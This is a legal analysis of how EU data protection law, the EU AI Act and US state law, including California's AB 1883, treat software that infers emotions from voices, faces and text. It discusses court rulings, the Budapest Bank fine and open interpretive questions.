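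The FTC may now be less willing to order companies to delete models. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The agency still requires some companies to delete data, as in its June order against the education company, but deleting a model is a bigger step.

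Wrongly shared data can be kept for years. According to the FTC, the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy in 2014 by giving users' photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai to train facial recognition models. OkCupid settled in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai said in April it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

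## How does European data protection law treat inferred emotions?

The GDPR's storage limits apply to every emotion score that a company can link to a person. Article 9 sets stricter rules for special category data, such as health data, and forbids anyone to process it unless a listed exception applies. Article 9 does not name emotion as a special category, so a score of "angry" is usually ordinary personal data. A score of "depressed" almost certainly counts as health data, and lawyers disagree about the cases in between.

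### Emotion and the list of special categories

Article 9 covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, health data, data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely.

The biometric category might seem to include any software that analyses a voice or face, but the GDPR's definition is narrow. Data count as biometric only if they come from technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 then adds a condition about purpose: the organisation must be processing the data in order to identify someone uniquely. (The EU's AI Act has a wider definition, with no identification requirement.)

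A business that uses the speaker search in AWS's call-analytics product to identify callers is processing special category data. If it uses only the product's voice tone analysis, it is not trying to identify anyone, so the biometric category does not apply, even though the same recording could yield a voiceprint. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gave a similar example in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Article 9 does not apply to a shop that sorts customers by age and gender to choose advertisements, as long as it does not create templates that identify them.

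The classification matters because it limits the legal grounds a company can use. All processing of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. One is that the processing is necessary for a contract, but an insurer can handle a complaint without scoring the caller's mood. Companies are more likely to rely on legitimate interests. This basis lets them process data without asking for consent if they have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and do not override the interests and rights of the people concerned.

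To process special category data, a company also needs an Article 9 exception, and legitimate interests is not one of them. A clinic can use the exception for medical care. An insurer that wanted to score callers for depression would normally need each caller's explicit consent.

### Two rulings on data that reveal something indirectly

The EU Court of Justice has twice considered data that do not appear sensitive but allow others to infer something sensitive. The first case, *OT* (C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* recounts that people who received public funds had to file declarations of interests, which were published online and included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". The applicant was challenging a penalty for not filing one.

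Article 9 does not list a partner's name as special category data, but readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU therefore ruled that publishing such names counts as processing special category data. The law firm Matheson concludes in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* that any data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information need both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception.

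In the second case, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), a pharmacist in Germany used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist was unlawfully processing customers' health data. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought that the orders were not health data (Fratini, 2024). He reasoned that an order supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the health of the person who placed it. For example, someone who buys an allergy remedy may be buying it for a relative.

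The Court disagreed in October 2024. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR*, it was enough that somebody could link the product, its medical use and an identifiable person. The judgment, which the law firm HÄRTING quotes in *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, treats the orders as health data even if the medicines are meant for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability and not with absolute certainty".

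The Court also drew on its 2023 ruling in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, under which Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the organisation was not trying to obtain it.

### Inferred depression and stress

Neither *OT* nor *Lindenapotheke* involved emotion inference, so applying them to it takes some extrapolation. Little is needed for a depression score, because it explicitly describes a named person's mental health, while a medicine order contains no explicit information about the buyer's health. If an insurer ran Kintsugi's free model on its calls, most of the model's flags would probably be wrong, but under the 2023 ruling the insurer could not argue that these errors keep the flags from being health data.

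A flag with a one-in-four chance of being right seems to be health data, because the GDPR's introductory recitals include "disease risk" in that category and an insurer would be buying the score to learn about that risk. The insurer could still argue that the flag falls short of "a certain degree of probability", because the Court set no minimum.

Stress is harder to classify. The same recitals mention a person's "physiological or biomedical state", which could describe a stress score calculated from the pulse in a facial video. There is also a strong case that a score is health data if an employer uses it to look for burnout. But if software labels a caller "stressed" because she is arguing about a bill, the label may reveal no more about her health than "angry" would.

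Whether a score counts as health data can also depend on how it is used. One low arousal score reveals little about a caller's health, but a long run of scores might indicate an episode of depression. Under the reasoning in *OT*, those scores could together be health data even if no single score was.

Lawyers mainly disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Since anyone can run a depression detector on half a minute of speech, a broad reading might turn every recorded phone call into health data. Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* warned after *OT* that almost any information could reveal something sensitive through deduction. It added that European regulators had already disagreed on whether merely using a dating app reveals a person's sexuality. HÄRTING calls the Court's interpretation of Article 9 "extremely broad", and according to a critique on Verfassungsblog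 (2025), the word "reveal" is hard to apply in practice when AI can make almost anything relevant.

Under a narrower reading, Article 9 would cover a recording only once an organisation analyses it to deduce something sensitive. The EDPB took a similar position on video footage in its 2020 guidelines, but those guidelines predate all three rulings, and the organisation's aim is irrelevant under the 2023 ruling. The narrower reading is still more workable for stored calls, because under the broad one almost every business that records its telephone line would need an Article 9 exception. The dispute matters less once a company has calculated a depression score, since Article 9 then applies under both readings.

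### Budapest Bank

The GDPR can make emotion scores very difficult to justify even when they are ordinary personal data, as in the Hungarian data protection authority's decision against Budapest Bank on 8 February 2022. The authority's summary is on the EDPB's website, titled *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

The bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software analysed the new recordings, searching for keywords and estimating the customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Designated employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back and ask why they were dissatisfied. The software stored the results with the recording for 45 days, during which staff could replay the call.

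The authority learned of the analysis during another procedure and opened an investigation in 2021. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly*.

The bank did not tell customers that it was analysing their emotions. According to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, its privacy notice contained nothing substantive about voice analysis and mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the bank went years without giving customers proper notice or a chance to object because it had decided that it was unable to do so.

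The bank relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers and working more efficiently. CMS explains why its written assessment of those interests failed:

- The bank bundled together several operations that served different interests, so nobody could judge whether each one was justified.
- It did not examine whether the analysis was proportionate, or how it affected customers, and it played down serious risks to their rights.
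- It left out customers' rights to be informed and to object, although both are conditions for relying on legitimate interests at all.

A separate data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky processing, had correctly concluded that the analysis posed a high risk. But it offered no real way to reduce that risk, and the safeguards it listed did not exist in practice.

The authority found infringements of eleven provisions, grouped here with the facts that bear most directly on each:

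| Provisions | What they require | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 5(1)(a) and 6(1) | Lawful, fair and open processing with a valid legal basis | Relied on an inadequate assessment of its interests |
| Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) | Specific purposes, and compatible further uses | Used service calls to find customers it might lose |
| Articles 12(1) and 13 | Clear information for the people concerned | Gave none about the emotion analysis |
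| Articles 21(1) and 21(2) | A right to object, which is absolute for direct marketing | Ran a system with no technical means of objecting |
| Articles 24(1), 25(1) and 25(2) | Safeguards built into the system and its default settings | Identified a high risk and went ahead without effective safeguards |

The authority ordered the bank to stop processing customers' emotional states and to continue the rest of the analysis only if the bank made it comply with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000 by the summary's conversion. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Budapest Bank Zrt* entry ranks this as the largest of the 75 Hungarian fines in its database.

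The bank also used the results to rate the quality of its employees' work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the authority required a separate weighing of interests for employees, who are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. Lewis Silkin adds that the bank had to inform them and limit the analysis to what its purpose required. The AI Act's workplace ban would now also cover much of this use.

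According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data that deserved closer scrutiny because of the risks of AI, not as special category data. That classification fits the GDPR's definition, because the bank already knew who its customers were and was not using their voices to identify them. The decision also came six months before *OT*, and the reported findings concern dissatisfaction and anger rather than illness.

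### Consent or a right to object?

Law firms disagree on whether a company could lawfully repeat Budapest Bank's analysis without consent. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the authority considered freely given, informed consent the only lawful basis for analyzing emotions in the voice. CMS says the authority "hinted" at this, and advises companies on how to rely on legitimate interests if they still choose to. The authority's published summary does not mention a consent requirement.

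If the stricter account is right, it matters less whether an inferred emotion counts as special category data. A Hungarian call centre would need consent to score anger as well as depression, although the consent would have to be explicit only where Article 9 applies. Asking employees for consent would solve little, because they often cannot refuse freely.

According to CMS, a company could still rely on legitimate interests if customers had a real chance to object. A person who objects under Article 21(1) must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A person who objects to direct marketing doesn't have to give reasons, and the company must always stop.

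The right to object is hard to use in time. Budapest Bank's software analysed each day's calls overnight, so a customer who found out the next morning could prevent further use of the score but not the analysis. CMS points out that an objection is worthless once the processing is over, a problem particularly for brief or one-off processing. A recorded message at the start of the call could announce the analysis and let the caller press a key to decline it. This would be close to asking for consent, except that the analysis would go ahead if the caller did nothing.

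### What the regulators have advised

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had already called for a broader ban before the Hungarian decision. In Joint Opinion 5/2021 on the draft AI Act, they described using AI to infer a person's emotions as "highly undesirable" and said the law should prohibit it, except in certain well-specified cases, such as health or research. The opinion was advice to legislators and did not change the GDPR, but the Hungarian authority cited it as evidence of the risk to fundamental rights.

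Britain kept the GDPR's definitions in its own law after leaving the EU. British courts may take account of *OT* and *Lindenapotheke* but do not have to follow them. In *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (October 2022), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned organisations about emotion analysis, which it considered riskier than using biometrics to identify people. It said that the data involved are sometimes special category data, and that it would act against organisations that used such technology irresponsibly.

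The ICO's deputy commissioner went further, saying that the office had yet to see any emotion AI develop "in a way that satisfies data protection requirements", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO warns of immature biometric* report. The judgement applied to the products of 2022 and left room for systems that are fully functional, accountable and backed by science, although the scientific condition is hard to meet for emotion inference.

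The ICO recognised the gap in the definitions at about the same time. Its *Biometrics insight report* notes that new uses in behavioural analysis and classification may fall outside the legal definitions of biometric data, even though researchers call them biometric. The ICO published detailed guidance in February 2024, but it deals with systems that recognise people. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *ICO publishes biometric data guidance*, data processed to identify someone count as special category data from the moment of collection. The guidance also treats biometric data as special category data if an organisation can use them to infer other sensitive information, such as ethnic origin. By the same logic, inferring depression from a voiceprint would involve health data.

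The ICO planned a second part of its biometric guidance, on classification, that would cover emotion recognition. *Biometric recognition*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, said that a call for evidence would come in 2024. *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition*, by the consultancy BABL AI, reported after June 2025 that the second part was still unfinished and that the ICO was reviewing the first because of a new data law. British companies therefore have a stern warning about emotion analysis, but much less detailed advice on it than on face recognition.

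### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. An early draft would have reversed much of the Court's case law on inferred data. According to PYMNTS, the leaked text limited special protection to data that "directly reveals" something sensitive about a specific person, and excluded information obtained by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. Depression scores inferred from a customer's voice might then have become ordinary personal data, and an insurer could have tried to justify using them by citing its legitimate interests.

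The Commission removed this change to the scope of sensitive data before publishing its proposed GDPR amendments. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, was "quite relieved", as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. Their text would let organisations rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system. Many AI developers already do so, but the legality of this is disputed (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The text would keep the right to object. It would allow special category data in training material only if the data remained there incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data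 out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

The exception for incidental data could make it easier for a call-analytics supplier to train an anger detector on recorded calls. It would not help a developer of depression detectors, who has to collect health labels deliberately.

Under another clause, pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people described. If a call centre gave a research firm a spreadsheet of coded emotion scores, the GDPR might not apply to the firm's use of it. The GDPR would still apply to a supplier that processes the scores on the call centre's behalf.

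Critics and supporters of the Council's text disagree about what the AI clause would do. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that it would automatically put companies' commercial interests above people's rights, and calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen maintains that companies would still have to weigh the two, because the legitimate-interests basis requires it. If noyb is right, a company in Budapest Bank's position could skip the assessment that failed in 2022. Both accept that the right to object would survive, so a system that gave customers no way to object would still break the law.

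None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, so in December 2026 the existing GDPR and the Court's broad reading of Article 9 still govern emotion scores.

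## What does the EU AI Act ban, and what does it leave open?

The GDPR allows a company to score its customers' anger if it has a legal basis and meets the law's other conditions. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates the software as a product, and its rules depend on where the software is used. The Act bans inferring emotions from the voice or face at work and in education, with narrow exceptions. Elsewhere it allows the practice but requires whoever uses the software to inform the people exposed to it. From December 2027 it will also impose stricter duties on new systems. A call centre in the EU may therefore use software to detect anger in a customer's voice, but not in an agent's.

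### Three sets of rules

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duty to inform the people exposed (Article 50) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties (Chapter III) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

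Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's largest fines. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for the ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which was added to Article 5 on 2 December 2026.

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

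The main guide to the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). For the high-risk class, the Commission has so far published only the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026, but it appears not to have come out by early December. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

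### Where the definition draws the line

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The ban refers only to AI systems "to infer emotions", but the European Commission's guidelines follow the definition and limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include the voice, facial expressions, posture, typing rhythm and heartbeat. The table pairs similar uses that the guidelines treat differently.

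| Banned at work | Not banned |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' anger through their voices | The call centre tracks its customers' anger through their voices |
| Software infers an employee's mood from the sound of the voice | Software infers mood from the words of a written text |
| Software infers that an employee is angry | Software detects that a professional driver is tired |
| Software concludes from a presenter's smile that she is happy | A device counts how often she smiles |
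| An employer monitors its staff for stress or burnout | A medical device infers emotions as part of a therapy |

In the right-hand column, only the customer scoring and the medical device count as emotion recognition. Those two uses are classed as high-risk and require a notice. The Act's rules on emotion recognition do not apply to the other three uses.

A European call centre that bought a product such as AuthentIQ, which scores both agent and customer, would have to switch off the scoring of agents. The Commission considers a system outside the ban if it is not aimed at employees and picks them up only by accident, as when software that looks for aggression in a football crowd also films the security staff. The organisation using the system must still make sure that those employees do not suffer as a result.

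An employer could also use software to rank its call agents by how angry their callers sounded. The software would infer only the callers' emotions, so the wording of the ban does not clearly cover the ranking. The Act's separate high-risk class for software that evaluates workers may apply instead.

The exclusion of text leaves a larger gap. An employer can have software transcribe every call and score the agent's words for warmth or hostility, as some "sentiment analysis" products do. The score is much the same as one based on the agent's voice, and it can affect pay in the same way. Software that analyses words and sound together, like AWS's voice tone analysis, would fall under the ban if an employer used it on staff. According to the Commission, calling the result an "attitude" instead of an emotion makes no difference.

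The AI Act's ban protects employees from having their feelings inferred, but does little about pressure to show feelings they do not have. For example, a broadcaster that counts its presenters' smiles learns nothing about how they feel. But if their pay depended on the count, they would have the same reason to look cheerful as they would under a system that claimed to read their mood.

The ban also doesn't clearly cover personality traits such as neuroticism, which Retorio's software inferred from job applicants' video interviews, because a lasting trait is neither an emotion nor an intention. A recruiter might therefore be allowed to infer that a candidate is generally anxious, but not that she is anxious now. The Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so such a product would still have to meet the duties that take effect in 2027. The ban would apply if the software inferred emotions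 as a step in building its personality profile.

Averaging many people's emotions does not necessarily take a system outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition. In 2025 the European Commission wrote that a system measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd does not infer the emotions of particular people. But its 2026 draft includes a concert system that screens individual people's faces, voices and movements to judge the audience's mood, and treats this as emotion recognition. Zenus's event cameras also analyse individual faces before averaging the results, so they would probably count too.

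### How far "work" and "education" extend

The European Commission interprets "workplace" and "education" broadly. The workplace includes shops, cars and video meetings, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also covers job applicants, because they too have less power than the organisation assessing them. Education includes universities, vocational schools, online courses and admissions tests.

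Whether a use is legal can depend on who requires it and what the software infers. A person may choose a language-learning app that reads emotions, but a school may not require pupils to use it. An exam-monitoring program may track where students look to catch cheating, but it may not also infer how anxious they are.

### Medical and safety exceptions

The ban exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Helping an autistic employee or student also qualifies as a medical reason. Measuring employees' wellbeing, motivation or job satisfaction does not, even if the employer means well.

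A safety reason must concern life or health, so preventing theft or fraud does not count. An employer could monitor the stress of someone working with dangerous chemicals if high stress created a specific danger, but could not reuse the readings to judge that person's work. The Commission expects this monitoring to be strictly necessary, limited in duration and number of people, and used only where nothing less intrusive would work. Member states may give workers more protection than the Act does, for instance by forbidding medical uses at work.

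Depression is hard to classify under these rules. The Commission writes that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but also that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work "would remain prohibited". The two statements are consistent only if depression counts as an emotional state as well as an illness. An employer could argue that its detector finds an illness and therefore falls outside the ban, but the employer would then be conceding that the scores are health data under the GDPR.

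Outside work and education, the Act does not ban depression screening. The European Commission classes systems as high-risk if they infer health from biometric data and use the result to sort people. Its example is software that looks for early signs of disease in the way patients walk. A separate ban on sorting people by biometric data covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, but not health. The main legal obstacle for an insurer that wanted to screen callers for depression would therefore be the GDPR's consent requirement.

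### What people must be told

Since August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition where it is legal have had to tell the people exposed to it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice can be written, spoken or an icon, but it must be easy to notice and understand, and it must come no later than the person's first exposure to the system. A line hidden in the terms of use is not enough. One of the Commission's examples is a message, shown before a video game starts, that the game is recording players' faces to capture their emotions.

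The duty also covers software that analyses recordings later. A bank that scored its calls overnight, as Budapest Bank did, would now have to tell callers about the analysis. The safest time to do so is at the start of the call.

Under the AI Act, a company only has to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, not why or what will happen to the result. The GDPR requires the company to explain its purposes, and the company can combine the two notices. A caller who hears only the AI Act notice would not learn whether the bank will use her score to help the agent calm her down or to decide which customers to keep. The Act also gives her no right to refuse the analysis and still be served.

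Software that uses biometric data to sort people by age or gender also requires a notice, even when it is not high-risk. A shop in the EU whose cameras estimated customers' age, gender and mood would have to tell them about both the sorting and the emotion recognition.

The Act exempts two groups of users from having to notify people. Those who use the software for purely personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers, so someone who analysed a friend's face on a video call out of curiosity would not have to tell the friend under the Act. The police are also exempt if the law permits them to use the system to detect, prevent or investigate crime and there are safeguards for other people's rights. This exemption is easier to meet than those for chatbots and deepfakes, which require a law that explicitly authorises use without a notice.

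### What the high-risk duties would add

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider will have to assess its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works and state its accuracy in the instructions. It will also have to protect the system against attacks and design it so that a person can oversee it. Deployers will have to follow the instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If the system helps make decisions about people, deployers will have to tell those people.

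The European Commission says that every emotion recognition system is high-risk unless it is banned. Some other systems on the high-risk list can avoid this classification if their providers show that they perform only a minor task, such as preparing a file for a human to assess. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, and scoring a customer's mood from her voice would usually count as profiling. Emotion recognition is also in the biometric group, the only group on the list whose products may need to be assessed by an outside body. A provider that fully follows the official standards can do the assessment itself.

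Under these duties, a call centre would see how accurate the product was before buying it, and regulators could ask for the evidence behind the accuracy figure. Better security would also make leaks of voices and scores less likely. But the duties deal mainly with whether a system works as promised, and none of them limits how many callers a company may score or how many emotions it may infer.

Checking for bias can require more sensitive data. To find out whether software wrongly labels callers from one ethnic group as angry, a developer may need to know the callers' ethnicity. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added an article that allows the use of such data in exceptional cases, when other data would not be enough. The developer must keep the sensitive data secure, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The rule also applies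 to many other AI systems, and to deployers as well as providers.

Many products may never have to meet the high-risk duties. A company that has lawfully sold or supplied at least one copy of a product in the EU before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives call-analytics suppliers a reason to launch early. Suppliers that often redesign their products will benefit less from the exemption, but the regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new recordings counts as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

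In the European Commission's view, this exemption covers only the high-risk duties, so callers must receive a notice even if the software is old. The Commission rejects a literal reading, under which older systems might also be exempt from the duty to inform people because "this Regulation" applies to them only after a significant change. The ban applies to both old and new systems.

### Does biometric data have to identify someone?

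Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition has no such requirement, and the European Commission concludes that each law keeps its own definition. On that reading, a call centre that analyses a customer's tone without identifying her by voice would be processing biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission seems to have disregarded recital 14 of the Act, which says that "biometric data" should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's definition. If a court applied the GDPR's requirement that such data allow or confirm a person's unique identification, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the Act's definition, and so outside the ban, the notice duty and the high-risk class.

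The Commission has the stronger case. A recital can help a court interpret a definition, but it cannot add a condition that the definition leaves out. The Commission's original 2021 proposal included the identification requirement, but the final law does not. The narrow reading would also make the ban easy to avoid, because a supplier could reduce each voice to measurements too coarse to identify anyone and still sell an anger score for every employee.

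However, both definitions apply only to personal data. If a company's shop cameras film recognisable faces, the company has only a weak argument that its data are anonymous and fall outside both definitions, even if the system stores no names and deletes each image within a fraction of a second.

### Are intentions covered?

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that watches an employee's face in meetings to predict whether she is about to resign. If the ban does not cover intentions, an employer could use such software, subject to the notice and high-risk rules.

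The Forum considers it unresolved whether the ban covers intentions as well as emotions. It reports that the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering both. The European Commission agrees, arguing that the ban and the other rules on emotion recognition should have a similar scope. However, the Commission does not define an intention, and its closest example, a student whom software judges to be "furious and about to become violent", combines an emotion with an intention.

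The text supports the narrower reading, since the legislators mentioned intentions in one place but not the other. A court might also hesitate to extend the ban beyond its wording when the fines are so large. The practical difference may be small, because software that uses someone's face to predict whether they will resign would probably have to detect something like unhappiness first, and that would be banned anyway.

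### Is training allowed?

The Act lists no exception for training people, but the European Commission allows one in its guidelines. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its agents if nobody responsible for personnel decisions sees the results and the results cannot affect an agent's assessment, promotion or working relationship. Schools may use it in role-play, such as to train actors or teachers, if it cannot affect students' grades or certificates.

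This exception fits the purpose of the ban, since an agent who learns privately that she sounds irritated is in a very different position from one whose manager receives the score. But it is hard to support from the text, which bans using AI systems to infer emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission says the medical and safety exceptions should be narrow.

A company that relies on the training exception is taking a risk, because a court could reject it. Agents would also have to trust that their scores stay private. Storing the scores only on the agent's own device would be safer, because a manager could not look at them later.

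### What if emotion inference is only a side feature?

Many products that can infer emotions have another main purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer participants' emotions.

The ban should cover an employer that uses a product's emotion feature, even if the product is mainly for something else. It applies to the use of AI systems to infer emotions and does not require that to be their main purpose. The European Commission's example of an exam-monitoring program supports this, since the program becomes illegal once a school also uses it to detect anxiety. A supplier also could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into separate parts, because the Commission counts parts that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

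The supplier's legal position is less certain when the feature is optional. A company might sell the same meeting assistant to employers, who are not allowed to use its emotion feature on their staff, and to market researchers, who are allowed to use it on volunteers. The European Commission suggests in a footnote to its 2025 guidelines that the ability to infer emotions can alone matter when a company puts a product on the market. A careful supplier would remove the feature from the version it sells to employers so that no manager could turn it on.

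### Should the other uses stay legal?

According to the Act's recitals, the ban exists because the science behind the technology is weak and because employees and students have less power than the organisations that would monitor them. The scientific doubts apply equally to customers, so only the difference in power can justify treating call-centre agents differently from the customers who call them.

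There is a reasonable case for keeping some uses legal, because a ban on every use would take away their benefits. The European Commission describes a smartwatch that helps its wearer recognise her own moods, and a game developer that measures players' excitement and frustration to improve its product. People can choose whether to wear the watch or test the game. Warning a call-centre agent that a caller is furious could make the conversation easier for both.

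The argument is much weaker for the police. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include body-worn cameras that use a person's gait, posture and face to assess whether they are likely to fight. Someone stopped by an officer is no freer to walk away than an employee in a meeting, and the officer could use force if the system wrongly labels that person "aggressive". Yet the Act does not ban such cameras, and the police may not even have to tell the person about them. The same is true of lie detectors and similar tools in policing and border control, which the Act treats as high-risk where other law permits them.

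The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had called for a general ban, which would have protected people stopped by the police better than the current law does. It would also have required legislators to write an exception for every harmless use, including the smartwatch and the game.

In the meantime, other parts of Article 5 still limit uses aimed at customers. They ban AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their age, disability or poverty in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A lender that used a caller's distress to pressure her into a ruinous loan might break those rules, but a shop that chose the right moment to offer a discount probably would not.

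### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine or order under the emotion ban by early December 2026, 22 months after it took effect. The closest sign of enforcement is in Denmark, where the digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections concerning banned AI practices, including in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). It is unclear whether the inspectors looked for emotion inference.

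The lack of cases does not show that employers are complying. Authorities could not impose fines under the Act until August 2025, and some member states were late in setting up their authorities. Breaches are also hard to spot from outside. An agent may know that software scores her calls without knowing whether it analyses her tone or only her words, and whether the scoring is legal can depend on that. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority, which can then ask the company how the software works.

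## What protection does United States law give?

The United States has no federal law aimed at emotion inference. Protection depends mainly on state laws, most of which legislatures wrote to address other subjects, such as voiceprints, wiretaps, lie detectors and health data. The main exception is California's AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which will prohibit employers from using AI to infer how their employees feel. Customers who speak to those employees by phone must still rely on the older laws, which restrict emotion inference only in particular circumstances.

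### California's ban at work

Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use an AI-based "workplace surveillance tool" on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data (measurements of activity in an employee's nervous system). A workplace surveillance tool is any system that collects employees' data, communications, behaviour or biometrics other than by a person watching them directly. The Act covers private companies, state and local government, public universities, and businesses that hire staff through a labour contractor.

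The Act does not set a start date. California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, and Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) gives 1 January 2027.

The ban is wider than the EU's in that it is not limited to biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on predicting a worker's emotional state from such data. An employer in the EU can still score an agent's transcribed words for hostility. The California Act forbids this because it infers the agent's emotional state from her communications. The Act also forbids using software to search staff emails for signs of frustration. Counting how often a cashier says "please" is probably still legal, because the count involves no conclusion about the cashier's feelings.

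The wording may also cover some inferences about customers. The employer must be using the tool "on employees", but the emotional state can be "an individual's", who need not be the employee. If a call centre ranked its agents by how angry their callers sounded, an agent could argue that her employer was using the tool on her to infer somebody's emotions. The employer would answer that the legislature meant to protect only employees' feelings. No court has had to decide this yet.

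The Act doesn't define "emotional state". Anger and happiness plainly qualify, but it is unclear whether tiredness or depression does. The Act has no exception for employees who consent, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by having them sign a consent form.

Job applicants appear to fall outside the Act. It defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer", and says that to employ means to "engage, suffer, or permit to work". A candidate in a video interview is not yet working for the company. An employer could apparently score her nervousness during the interview, but would have to stop once it hired her.

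The California Consumer Privacy Act gives job applicants to larger companies rights such as finding out what data a company holds about them and asking for its deletion, but these rights do not stop the company from inferring their emotions. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act addresses the problem more directly. Since 2020, it has required employers to tell applicants before AI analyses their video interview, explain how the AI works and obtain their consent.

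### Safety and defence

The Act's clause on safety is ambiguous. It permits an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as an exception for safety, under which a trucking company may infer its drivers' anger to prevent crashes. An employee could read the final condition as covering safety tools too, so that a camera used to detect accidents is legal only if it does not infer emotions.

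The comma after "safety" supports the employer's reading. Courts also usually try to give every clause some effect, and on the employee's reading the whole clause would permit only what the Act never banned.

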